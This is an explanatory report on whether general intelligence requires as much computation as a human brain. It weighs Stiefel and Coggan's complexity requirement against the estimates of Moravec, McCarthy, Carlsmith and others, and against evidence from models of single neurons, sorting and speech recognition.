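# Does General Intelligence Require as Much Computation as a Human Brain?

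## The claim that general intelligence needs brain-scale computation

The complexity requirement is the claim that a machine can equal human intelligence only if it performs computation of the same order of magnitude per unit of time as a human brain. If the claim is true, it sets a minimum for the hardware and electricity a human-level machine would need, which is why people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) argue about it. Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan state it most plainly in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), published in Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence. They posit that equivalence requires "the same magnitude of complexity of computations per time", along with comparable and intelligible outputs.

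They then rule out two possible counterexamples. The first is a shortcut, a method that produces the same outputs as another with much less computation. Their example is 20,000 lines of very clever program code, which they refuse to count as a solution. The second is success in a limited domain, such as navigating a maze or producing text. In their view, a robot that navigates a maze as well as a person, or recombines its training data faster, is still not as intelligent as a person, because that would take the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation.

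The claim is about the amount of computation, so a machine could meet the requirement without copying the brain. Stiefel and Coggan compare an ox with a car, which operate quite differently but must do the same work to pull a cart a given distance. They also reject the view that only living organisms can reach a high level of cognition. They use "complexity" sometimes for the number of computations and sometimes for the intricacy of the machine that carries them out, but their energy argument depends on the first meaning. They call the requirement for brain-scale computation a presumption, and they use it to estimate that a superintelligence would consume far more power than any industrial country generates.

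Opponents reply that the brain is evidence of how much computation is enough for human intelligence, and that evolution did not necessarily find the design that needs the least computation. They would call a program just as intelligent as a person if it could learn and do everything a person can with a thousandth of the brain's computation.

### Terms and basic figures

This report defines general intelligence by performance, as the ability to learn and perform the broad range of cognitive tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. Stiefel and Coggan consider intelligence to be the product of a very large number of computations. If the definition included that condition, the claim that general intelligence needs a lot of computation would be true by definition and could not be tested.

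Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. In 2020 a V100, a processor widely used in AI research, performed about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost roughly $10,000, according to *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when Stiefel and Coggan wrote, performed about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s and drew 21 megawatts. Earlier authors used MIPS, millions of instructions per second, which converts only roughly to FLOP/s.

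The complexity requirement concerns how fast the finished system computes. A computer also needs enough memory and bandwidth, because, as Carlsmith points out, its arithmetic units sit idle if it cannot store the information it needs or move it fast enough. Training a system can also take far more computation than running it. The image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture, but training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times more.

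The standard estimate is that the human brain has 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells. About 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces the 86 billion figure to a study of only four male brains, so the average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A second team used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and got a range of 61 to 73 billion. These differences hardly matter for estimating how much computation general intelligence needs, because they amount to less than a factor of two, while estimates of the brain's computation differ by many factors of ten.

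Neurons pass signals to each other through synapses, of which a brain has between 10^14 and 10^15. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, reach 5 × 10^14 by assuming 5,000 synapses for each of 100 billion neurons. The brain runs on roughly 12 to 20 watts. Stiefel and Coggan use 12, and *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), a report from a London think tank, uses a round 10. Converting any of these figures into a count of operations requires further assumptions about what a neuron or a synapse computes.

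### Raw power or better ideas

People have argued about how much hardware machine intelligence needs for about as long as electronic computers have existed. Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He guessed that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 bits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

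Turing based this number on estimates of the brain's storage, which in his day ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He inclined to the lower values, believed that only a very small fraction was used for the higher types of thinking, and supposed that most of the rest held visual impressions. For scale, he put the Encyclopaedia Britannica at 2 × 10^9 bits. The Manchester computer on which he worked held about 165,000 bits, so a machine of the size he proposed would need roughly six thousand times as much memory. He thought existing machines were already fast enough, since their parts ran about a thousand times faster than the nerve cells they corresponded to. He saw the problem as mainly one of programming, and reckoned that sixty people, each writing a thousand digits a day for fifty years, might finish the job if none of their work had to be discarded.

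This bears on the complexity requirement only indirectly. Turing's figure is for storage, not operations per second, and his remark about speed compares single parts, whereas billions of neurons work at once in a brain. The standard he set was also well below general intelligence, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view. Still, he clearly expected a machine to need only a small part of what the brain has.

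The boldest early case for hardware came from Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*. Hans Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford and later a well-known roboticist, compared the nervous system with the PDP-10, a standard computer in AI laboratories. He made the comparison in two ways:

- Human vision, by his estimate, applies 10,000 simple operations to a million-pixel image every second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it fell short by a factor of 1.6 million. He cut this to about 100,000, because a general-purpose computer can skip operations that a given picture does not need.
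- He assumed 40 billion neurons, each of which can switch on or off about a thousand times a second. That comes to 4 × 10^13 bits per second, about a million times the PDP-10's maximum.

Moravec thought that this shortage distorted the whole field. He argued that researchers were spending years looking for ways to save computation that might not exist, when more power would let them try crude methods and improve the ones that worked. He compared this to flight: "With enough power anything will fly", and people who already have bad aeroplanes can refine the aerodynamics more easily. He expected the gap to close in about ten years. In a later recollection, *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he puts his estimate from those years at about 10^12 operations per second and says that people at the time found it "horribly pessimistic".

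In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) raised his own figure a hundredfold, to 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. He reasoned that robot vision programs need about 1,000 MIPS to match the retina, and that the brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina. He also argued from history. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the machines that AI researchers could afford stayed at around 1 MIPS, and the field "marked time". Once researchers had faster machines, programs began to read text and recognise speech. Moravec forecast that cheap computers would reach the brain's level in the 2020s. If his retina-based figure is right, the V100 shows that hardware is roughly on that schedule, though he had hoped for a price nearer $1,000.

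It is less clear that hardware was what held AI back. The economist Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that Moravec had taken his examples from fields such as chess, vision and speech, which many researchers had avoided because they thought too little computing power was available. Those researchers had chosen areas where they thought the shortage was of knowledge, and progress there need not follow processor speed. This objection seems fair. In his reply, Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines, but maintained that under current circumstances computer power was "the pacing factor for AI".

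John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, doubted these claims from the start. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), written the same month as the essay, he saw no guarantee that the ideas then current would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec wanted. He thought that existing computers, "well enough programmed", could reach that level. He also called it fallacious to favour neural nets because animals have them, since evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer can.

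For decades, McCarthy rejected the claim that general intelligence needs brain-scale computation. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), an introduction for lay readers, he gives his opinion that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He took heavy computation as a sign that programmers did not understand the problem. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did many millions of times as much computation as he thought the game required, because its designers did not understand how people divide a position into parts and analyse each separately.

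This opinion is hard to test. In the fifty years since McCarthy's notes, nobody has written a program that gives a 1970s computer anything close to human-level intelligence. That surely counts against him to some extent, but repeated failure cannot show that no such program exists. People who contrast him with Moravec also tend to leave out that he conceded in the same notes that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include" the million-fold increase in power.

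### Three questions that people run together

That concession removes much of the disagreement between the two men. McCarthy was talking mainly about what is possible, and Moravec about the quickest way to achieve it. Disputes about brain-scale computation often confuse different questions in this way, so it helps to ask three questions separately.

Brain-scale computation is sufficient for general intelligence if some program would give a computer with the brain's FLOP/s the full range of human abilities. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Both figures assume the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. Stiefel and Coggan do not dispute sufficiency as such, since they accept that a machine superintelligence is possible in principle.

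**Is it necessary in principle?** The complexity requirement is the claim that every possible program with human abilities would need about as much computation as the brain, which McCarthy rejected. Necessity is much harder to establish than sufficiency, because one working example proves that an amount is enough, but proving that nothing smaller would do requires ruling out all the programs that nobody has thought of yet. Carlsmith says explicitly that his methods do not reveal the minimum, because the most efficient way to perform a task may not resemble the brain's way.

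**Will the first systems that people build use that much?** This is a forecast about engineering. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) is a sceptical paper about how soon machines with general intelligence will arrive. It treats it as known that brain-scale computation is enough, and sees good arguments both that the first such machines will need far more and that they will need far less. Moravec's views from 1976 mostly belong here. He presumed that physics allows things functionally equivalent to human beings but "vastly smaller and more efficient", so he can hardly have believed that general intelligence strictly requires as much computation as the brain uses. He also expected engineers who build in stages to end up with designs less efficient than the best possible one.

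One can consistently think that a laptop would be enough with the ideal program and that the first human-level system will still fill a data centre. Stiefel and Coggan can dismiss every shortcut in advance only if brain-scale computation is necessary in principle. Their conclusion about the foreseeable future needs only the weaker premise that nobody will find a large enough shortcut soon. Evidence for that premise, such as the amount of computation that existing systems use, does little to support necessity in principle.

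Consciousness is a separate question from these. Turing granted that there is some mystery about it, but did not think we had to solve it before deciding whether a machine could do well in his game. *Energetics of the brain and AI* also treats consciousness as likely irrelevant to instrumental intelligence, the kind used to achieve goals. Someone could believe both that experience depends on the detailed workings of a living brain and that a far smaller computation would match everything the brain can do.

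## What a brain's computation is and how it is estimated

To apply the complexity requirement, we need a figure for the brain's computation per second. Nobody has measured it, and researchers disagree about what a measurement would count. People also use the word "complexity" for at least four different quantities.

### Four quantities called complexity

Stiefel and Coggan's energy argument depends on the number of operations per second, which measures how busy a machine is, not how much useful work it does. A chip that only multiplied zeros could run at full speed without working anything out. According to a white paper by the chip maker Cerebras, cited by Carlsmith, ordinary hardware running deep-learning systems wastes 50 to 98 per cent of its multiplications because so many of the numbers being multiplied are zeros.

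Computational complexity theory instead studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the problem. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes about n² steps, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. A slow computer performs the same steps as a fast one but takes longer. Even a problem that can be stated in few bits may require an enormous amount of computation. RSA-240 is a number of only about 800 bits, but finding its prime factors took roughly 900 core-years, the work that one processor core would do in 900 years. Carlsmith raises this point because several experts told him that a neuron must compute something fairly simple, given how few bits go in and come out. That does not follow in general, but he thinks the argument may well hold for neurons, which don't seem to be solving problems like factoring.

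Mathematicians also measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The first trillion digits of pi have very low complexity by this measure, since a short program generates them, although it has to run for a long time. A trillion random digits have about the highest complexity possible, yet producing them takes no computation except copying. Stiefel and Coggan confuse program length with operations per second when they give 20,000 lines of very clever code as an example of a shortcut. A program of that length could take a supercomputer years to run, so its length does not show that it computes less than a brain. Brains also start from a fairly short description. The human genome holds at most about a gigabyte, far too little to specify 10^14 or more synapses one by one.

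Finally, people call a thing complex because it has many parts that interact on many levels. A hurricane is complex in this sense, from its droplets to its bands of cloud, and forecasting one can occupy a supercomputer. But a hurricane is not intelligent, and nobody could use it to do the supercomputer's other work. Carlsmith uses this example to point out that a system may take a powerful computer to predict without being able to do what that computer can. The computation needed to simulate a brain therefore does not necessarily measure what the brain achieves.

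Even someone who sticks to operations per second has to decide what counts as an operation. Take an early game console that runs Donkey Kong on a version of the 6502 processor. One person could count every switching transistor, another every logic gate, and another the steps of the game's program, such as moving a barrel or checking for a collision. All of these descriptions are correct, and the counts differ enormously. Carlsmith gives two examples of how far off a low-level count can be:

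- One project simulated a 6502 transistor by transistor on a computer running at about 1 GHz. The simulated chip managed 1 kHz, a thousandth of its original speed, so the host spent about a million ticks of its clock on each tick of the original.
- A V100 has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks a billion times a second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can actually do.

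Someone who only wants to play Donkey Kong can ignore the transistors in the chip that runs it, but nobody yet knows which level of description of a brain corresponds to the game. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether standard neuroscience methods would find the right level in a simulated 6502 microprocessor, where they could observe and change anything. The methods found interesting structure in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

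### Four ways to ask how many FLOP/s equal a brain

A question like "how many FLOP/s equal a brain?" can mean several things. Carlsmith distinguishes four and finds a problem with each:

- How many FLOP/s does a system need to perform the brain's tasks by any method at all? A brain is only one example of such a system, so studying it does not reveal the minimum.
- How many does it need if it must also work in a brain-like way? The answer depends on how close the likeness has to be, and he knows of no natural standard that picks out a single number. A loose enough standard drops out altogether and leaves only task performance.
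- How many does it need if people must also be able to find the system by some realistic training process or engineering effort? This depends on what kinds of systems are findable, which is a large question in itself.
- How many FLOP/s does the brain have in the sense in which a computer has them? He suggests that this either reduces to asking about task performance or brain-likeness, or raises new questions of its own.

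He illustrates the difficulty with an analogy to bridges. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river, and you know of only one other bridge. If that bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, you can count them and conclude that 100,000 are enough. But you do not know whether 20,000 would be enough, because you have not studied the theory of bridges. If the bridge is steel, you can ask how many bricks would do the same job, but asking how many bricks it is "equivalent" to makes little sense until you say what you want to know.

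Carlsmith therefore uses the brain only to estimate how many FLOP/s are enough. The complexity requirement concerns the minimum, which a brain-based estimate could supply only if the brain were close to the best possible design. Carlsmith reports that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised the project, expected the brain's methods for at least some tasks to be close to maximally efficient and to use most of its resources. If so, the brain's figure would be near the minimum for a system that had to do everything a person can. That would support the requirement, but Carlsmith did not investigate whether Christiano was right.

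### Counting signals between neurons

He puts the most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. To decide what the model can leave out, he looks at signals between cells. What happens inside a cell can affect performance only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that produces the same outgoing signals from the same incoming ones can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry.

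The main signals are spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel from a neuron to its synapses and so to other neurons. The arithmetic has two parts:

- **Synapses:** 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spike per second, make 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. At 1 to 100 FLOP each, that comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
- **Neurons:** 10^11 neurons, each needing 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s to work out when to fire, also come to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

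Carlsmith uses a lower firing rate than many earlier estimates, which often assumed around 100 spikes per second. He bases it mostly on the brain's energy budget. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Assuming 100 spikes per second would raise the synapse figures at least a hundredfold.

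The low figure of 1 FLOP per spike is enough if an arriving spike only raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount, which a program can represent with one addition. The high figure of 100 leaves some margin above the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOP for modeling how this effect changes over about 20 milliseconds. For the firing decision, the low end is enough to model each neuron as a simple unit like those in artificial neural networks, updated a hundred times a second. The high end is enough to simulate every neuron with the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the electric currents through a cell's membrane.

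An estimate of the brain's computation must also include learning. One common type of learning rule strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on either side of it, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The method that most artificial networks use to learn roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Some changes in the brain are also very slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of the tiny spines on which synapses form appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Carlsmith concludes that another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike is probably enough to cover learning. He expects other kinds of signalling to add little, because hormone-like chemicals drift slowly and reach whole groups of cells, and the brain's non-neuronal cells are about as numerous as neurons but each uses only about 3 per cent as much energy.

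His overall range is therefore 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. A strict sum of the three budgets would be three times higher at both ends, but he thinks giving it would suggest more precision than the estimates have.

The range could easily be wrong in either direction. It may be too low because it assumes that a synapse needs no computation when no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step, which for a whole brain would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s with one-millisecond steps, even at one FLOP per update. Some neurons in the hearing system of owls detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds, and if the whole brain needed such precision, the figure would be much higher. The range may also be too high, because the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons often varies along only about ten dimensions. This may be because single neurons are unreliable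 and the brain uses many of them to represent one quantity, which a digital computer would not have to do. Carlsmith finds the reasons for lower figures more convincing, but he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates, and that he is a philosopher by training, not a neuroscientist.

### Scaling up from vision

Moravec's estimate from the retina uses what Carlsmith calls the functional method, which takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up the computation for that job to the whole brain. Moravec treated the retina as a device that detects edges and motion and sends the results to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. He allowed 100 calculations per fibre, ten times a second, which makes 10^9 calculations per second. But the retina also anticipates motion, adjusts to the level of light and signals when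 something expected fails to appear. Artificial networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells need about 10^7 to 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina.

It is unclear how to scale these estimates from the retina to the brain, which has roughly a thousand times as many neurons but up to a million times as many synapses. Depending on the scaling factor, Moravec's figure gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain, and the newer networks give 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith treats the higher figures as weak evidence that his own range is too low. He is surprised that the functions Moravec omitted would need ten thousand times as much computation as the ones he included, and suspects that part of the gap arises because Moravec was reproducing what the retina achieves, while the newer models reproduce its exact spikes.

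He also based an estimate on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do, uses 10^9 FLOP per image. At ten images a second, roughly the human rate, it needs 10^10 FLOP/s. In the middle case of his summary for Open Philanthropy, he assumes that 1 per cent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, does comparable work, and that fully matching human vision would take 100 times as much computation. Scaled up to the whole brain, this gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other assumptions give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He calls these inputs "very made-up", so the close match with his mechanistic range is weak evidence for either estimate.

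### What energy and wiring allow

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy that erasing one bit of information must dissipate at a given temperature. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, one joule is enough to erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits, as Sharma (2026) calculates in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, a paper on how much machine thinking a civilisation's energy could support. The limit matters for arithmetic because ordinary operations discard information. For example, you cannot tell from the answer 12 alone whether the numbers multiplied were 3 and 4 or 2 and 6.

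A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each FLOP erased only one bit, an ideal computer could perform at most that many FLOP/s on the same power. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith lowers this limit to about 10^21 FLOP/s for eight-bit arithmetic, and to about 10^19 FLOP/s for current designs of multiplying circuits.

The argument for this ceiling has gaps. The brain need not work by anything like FLOPs, and some physical processes can do with very little energy what takes a digital machine much more. An analogue circuit, for example, can add two currents by joining their wires. In theory, a computer can also perform very complicated calculations while erasing hardly any bits. Even so, the experts Carlsmith consulted mostly thought that the true requirement is far below the ceiling. He cites one estimate that neurons and synapses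 use between a hundred thousand and a hundred million times the thermodynamic minimum energy. The Landauer limit can only set an upper bound on the complexity requirement, so it gives no reason to think that a machine with a person's abilities needs anywhere near 10^21 FLOP/s, or even 10^12.

The communication method estimates the brain's computation from how fast it can move information. Arithmetic units sit idle when data reaches them too slowly, so a sensible design keeps computation and communication in proportion. Open Philanthropy's summary reports two attempts, neither of which Carlsmith checked. Christiano thought that the brain's communication capacity was comparable to that of a V100 or somewhat worse, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts treated each spike through a synapse as one step along a network and got 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps per second.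 In eight leading supercomputers, the ratio of FLOP/s to steps per second was about 500 to 600. The same ratio would give the brain 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is at least a hundred times Christiano's estimate.

Carlsmith bases the probabilities given earlier on all of this, and he thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough. His median estimate for one type of brain model is also about 10^15 FLOP/s.

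### How the level of description moves the number

All of these estimates depend on the level of description, which is how much detail a model of the brain includes. In 2004, Eugene Izhikevich compared how much computation common models of a single neuron require. His own model takes 13 FLOP to simulate a millisecond of a neuron's activity, and a Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about 1,200. He argues that his model reproduces the same kinds of firing behaviour. If he is right, using his model instead lowers the estimate of a neuron's computation by about 99 per cent while still reproducing those kinds of behaviour.

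David Beniaguev and colleagues reached a very different figure in 2020. They trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed model of one large cortical neuron from its inputs. This required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron to run. The neuron's output was hard to predict because of one type of receptor, called NMDA. When they removed its effects from the detailed model, a network with a single layer of 128 hidden units could predict the output.

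| Model of one neuron | FLOP per simulated millisecond | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial neuron, updated every 10 milliseconds | 0.1 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1,200 | 10^17 |
| Network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Detailed model that the network imitates | perhaps 10^10 | perhaps 10^24 |

Beniaguev and colleagues provide probably the best evidence for a very high figure, because they worked from the behaviour of a realistic neuron and not just from a list of its parts. Even so, they expect that a smaller network would do. In Carlsmith's breakdown, more than half of the computation comes from the first layer, which reads a window of 35 time steps from 1,278 synapses. At the firing rates he uses, nearly all of those readings would be zeros, which a program could skip. That would cut the total by less than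 two-thirds, so it does not account for the high figure. The hurricane example raises a more serious objection, which is that predicting a neuron exactly may take a large network even though the neuron does nothing that requires one. Beniaguev and colleagues propose a good test, which is to teach a single neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do this.

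Counting molecules gives even higher estimates. The philosopher Paul Thagard proposed in 2002 that the brain's proteins might count as processors, not just its neurons, and estimated 10^21 calculations per second. In the passage that Carlsmith quotes, Thagard multiplies a billion proteins per neuron by 100 billion neurons and gets 10^17, but the product is 10^20. Correcting this would presumably make his total a thousand times higher. The error matters less than the assumption that active proteins count as processors. Liver cells are also full of active proteins, so counting them doesn't show how much computation the brain does.

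In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published the widest range of estimates for the computation needed to simulate a brain, which means reproducing its internal workings and not only its performance. Their figures run from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons, through 10^18 for individual spiking neurons and 10^25 for the cell's chemistry, to 10^43 for the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, the consensus was that the right level lay somewhere between spiking neurons and cell chemistry. The attendees were not a random sample, and the estimates for those two levels differ by a factor of ten million.

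Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, say that it is still unresolved which biological details a faithful model needs, and that only experiments can settle this. They use "emulation" for a model that reproduces internal workings at a chosen level, and "simulation" for one that only matches outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary omits. They also report that large clusters of processors have run simplified models approaching the scale of a human brain, and that the main hardware bottlenecks for mammalian brains are now memory and the connections between chips. Years earlier, Izhikevich could not store the roughly 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths that his own large simulation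 needed, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step.

This spread is awkward for the complexity requirement, because "the same order of magnitude" has a definite meaning only if the brain's own figure is known to within a factor of about ten, and the choice of level changes that figure by a factor of up to 10^28. Defenders could reply that most of these levels are irrelevant, since nobody thinks that intelligence depends on the path of each molecule. That seems right, but the reason for ignoring the molecules is that a model can perform as well without them, and opponents give the same reason for accepting shortcuts. Anyone who stops at neurons and synapses because nothing below them affects performance needs a separate argument for why engineers may not simplify further.

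Papers from 2026 mostly adopt a convention. Sharma uses 10^16 FLOP/s for a brain, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and attributes the range to differences in what people count. Counting spikes through synapses gives the low end, and adding the processing inside a neuron's branches and slower chemical signals raises it. The central figure is ten times what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) forecasts how many mind-like AI systems there will be, and is warier of such conversions. He notes that counting basic operations avoids having to decide where one AI system ends and the next begins, but requires some sense of what the different numbers mean. Instead, he mainly counts the roles that AI systems will fill.

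Sharma calls the brain figure of 10^16 FLOP/s a rough yardstick and does not claim that silicon running at that speed would reproduce a human mind. This caution is sensible, because one of NVIDIA's 2026 Rubin processors has an advertised speed of 5 × 10^16 operations per second, equal to about five brains by that yardstick. The advertised speed is for four-bit numbers in a "sparse" mode, which counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

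## The argument for the requirement, premise by premise

Stiefel and Coggan give their reasons for the complexity requirement at several points in their paper and never set them out as a single argument. Put in order, they come to roughly this:

1. Intelligence is the product of a very large number of computations.
2. The same output takes the same amount of computation whatever machine produces it, just as pulling a cart a given distance takes the same work from an ox as from a car.
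3. Clever code that seems to get by with less is not robust, flexible or adaptable, so it does not really produce the same output.
4. Therefore, a machine can equal human intelligence only if it does as much computation per unit of time as a human brain.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the premises. The premises concern the total computation a task takes, while the conclusion concerns how much a machine does each second. A machine that did the same computation a thousand times more slowly would be consistent with the premises but not with the conclusion. The argument also needs the premise that a machine must think about as fast as a person, which seems reasonable and which the philosopher Daniel Dennett has argued for. The original premises have more serious problems.

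### How much a single neuron computes

Nobody disputes that a brain computes a great deal, but Stiefel and Coggan also need to show that a machine could not leave most of this computation out. Their main evidence is the complexity of single neurons. They accept that a machine need not simulate voltages travelling along a cell's branches, but they think its units will have to relate inputs to outputs in a similarly complex way. Most artificial networks use "point neurons", simple units that add up their inputs and apply one fixed function. They say that these "will certainly not suffice".

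Neuroscientists widely agree that point neurons leave out a lot. Tomaso Poggio, one of the founders of computational neuroscience, calls them "caricatures of biological neurons" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). The best evidence that the omissions matter comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who needed a seven-layer network to predict the output of one modelled neuron. In his doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), Beniaguev argues that a neuron recognises patterns in time as well as in space. He added two biological features to a simple model neuron: several contacts from each incoming fibre, and the filtering of signals along the cell's branches. The model could then learn, by a simple rule, to fire at precise moments in response to particular patterns. According to the review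 *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, human cortical neurons are also harder for a deep network to imitate than the corresponding rat neurons, partly because their branches are larger and more elaborate.

However, the size of the network needed to imitate a neuron depends heavily on its design. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) imitated the same detailed cell model with a design that has slowly fading memory units. To reach the accuracy that Beniaguev and colleagues had set as good enough, the earlier network needed about 10 million adjustable numbers, the new design about 53,000, and a version that first groups neighbouring synapses into branches about 8,000. Fewer adjustable numbers do not necessarily mean less computation, but the new design also predicted better for any given amount of computation.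 So within a few years, researchers had found a large shortcut for imitating the neuron, the component that was supposed to rule shortcuts out. An accurate imitation still needed 10 to 20 memory units, far more than traditional simple models have.

A complex cell can also do a simple job. Quanta Magazine describes a maggot neuron that has 130 inputs and 200 outputs but only signals how far the animal's body has stretched.

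It is unclear why neurons are so complex. In *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the point neurons in a standard image classifier with neurons that had 4, 16 or 64 branches, and used fewer of them to keep the total number of parameters the same. The branched neurons learned about as well as the point neurons, as long as the network kept at least a quarter of its original number of neurons. Their advantage was that fewer neurons send fewer signals, which matters because moving data takes a lot of energy. By one estimate that Wu and colleagues cite, fetching two numbers from a computer's memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. The brain's complex neurons may therefore be mainly a way to reduce wiring. But the branches in this experiment only summed their inputs and applied a fixed function, so it did not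 test the precise timing that Beniaguev emphasises.

Some evidence also supports Stiefel and Coggan. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) built networks out of the memory-based neurons and asked how best to divide a fixed budget of parameters between more neurons and more complex ones. Neurons of intermediate complexity did best both at adding spoken digits and at predicting the next character of Wikipedia text. When they quadrupled the budget on the text task, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. Intermediate complexity was also best when they fixed the number of FLOPs instead. This suggests that very simple units are not the most efficient choice, and that larger networks benefit from more complex ones. It does not show that simple units can't do the job,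 because the networks also kept improving when only the number of neurons grew.

### Oxen, cars and sorting

The argument depends mostly on the cart analogy. If a cart resists with a force of 200 newtons, pulling it one kilometre takes 200,000 joules of work, whatever does the pulling. Stiefel and Coggan infer that any thinker must likewise do a certain amount of work to have a given thought. But even for carts, better bearings or steel rails would reduce the work needed, and the ox and the car use very different amounts of food and fuel to do the same work.

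Nothing comparable fixes the amount of computation used to produce an output. Anders Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. A standard sorting method makes roughly 10,000 comparisons. In an hour, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s, the figure Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, would do 3.6 × 10^18 operations. Most of these have nothing to do with the list, since the person is also seeing, breathing and sitting upright. But even if only a millionth of them were used for sorting, the person would still use hundreds of millions of times as many operations as the computer.

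Sandberg attributes the difference to the level at which each does the task. A person has to represent every item slowly and redundantly and move it in steps that take seconds, while a computer stores the list compactly and works on it directly. He expects that someone could wire biological neurons to sort quickly, but human thinking does not use them that way.

Stiefel and Coggan's premise was supposed to hold for outputs in general, just as moving a cart takes the same work however it is pulled. Sorting is not intelligence, but if the premise fails for sorting, they need a separate reason why it holds for general intelligence, and they do not give one.

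Sandberg also uses speech recognition to test high estimates of the brain's computation. In 2015, the physicist Lawrence Krauss claimed that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. Sandberg calculates that this implies up to 10^22 operations per second. Graphics processors of the time could already transcribe speech fairly well. If the same output always took the same computation, understanding speech would take only about a hundred-billionth of the brain's computation, which Sandberg finds hard to believe. The objection is much weaker against lower estimates. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, understanding speech would take about a ten-thousandth of its computation, which does not sound absurd.

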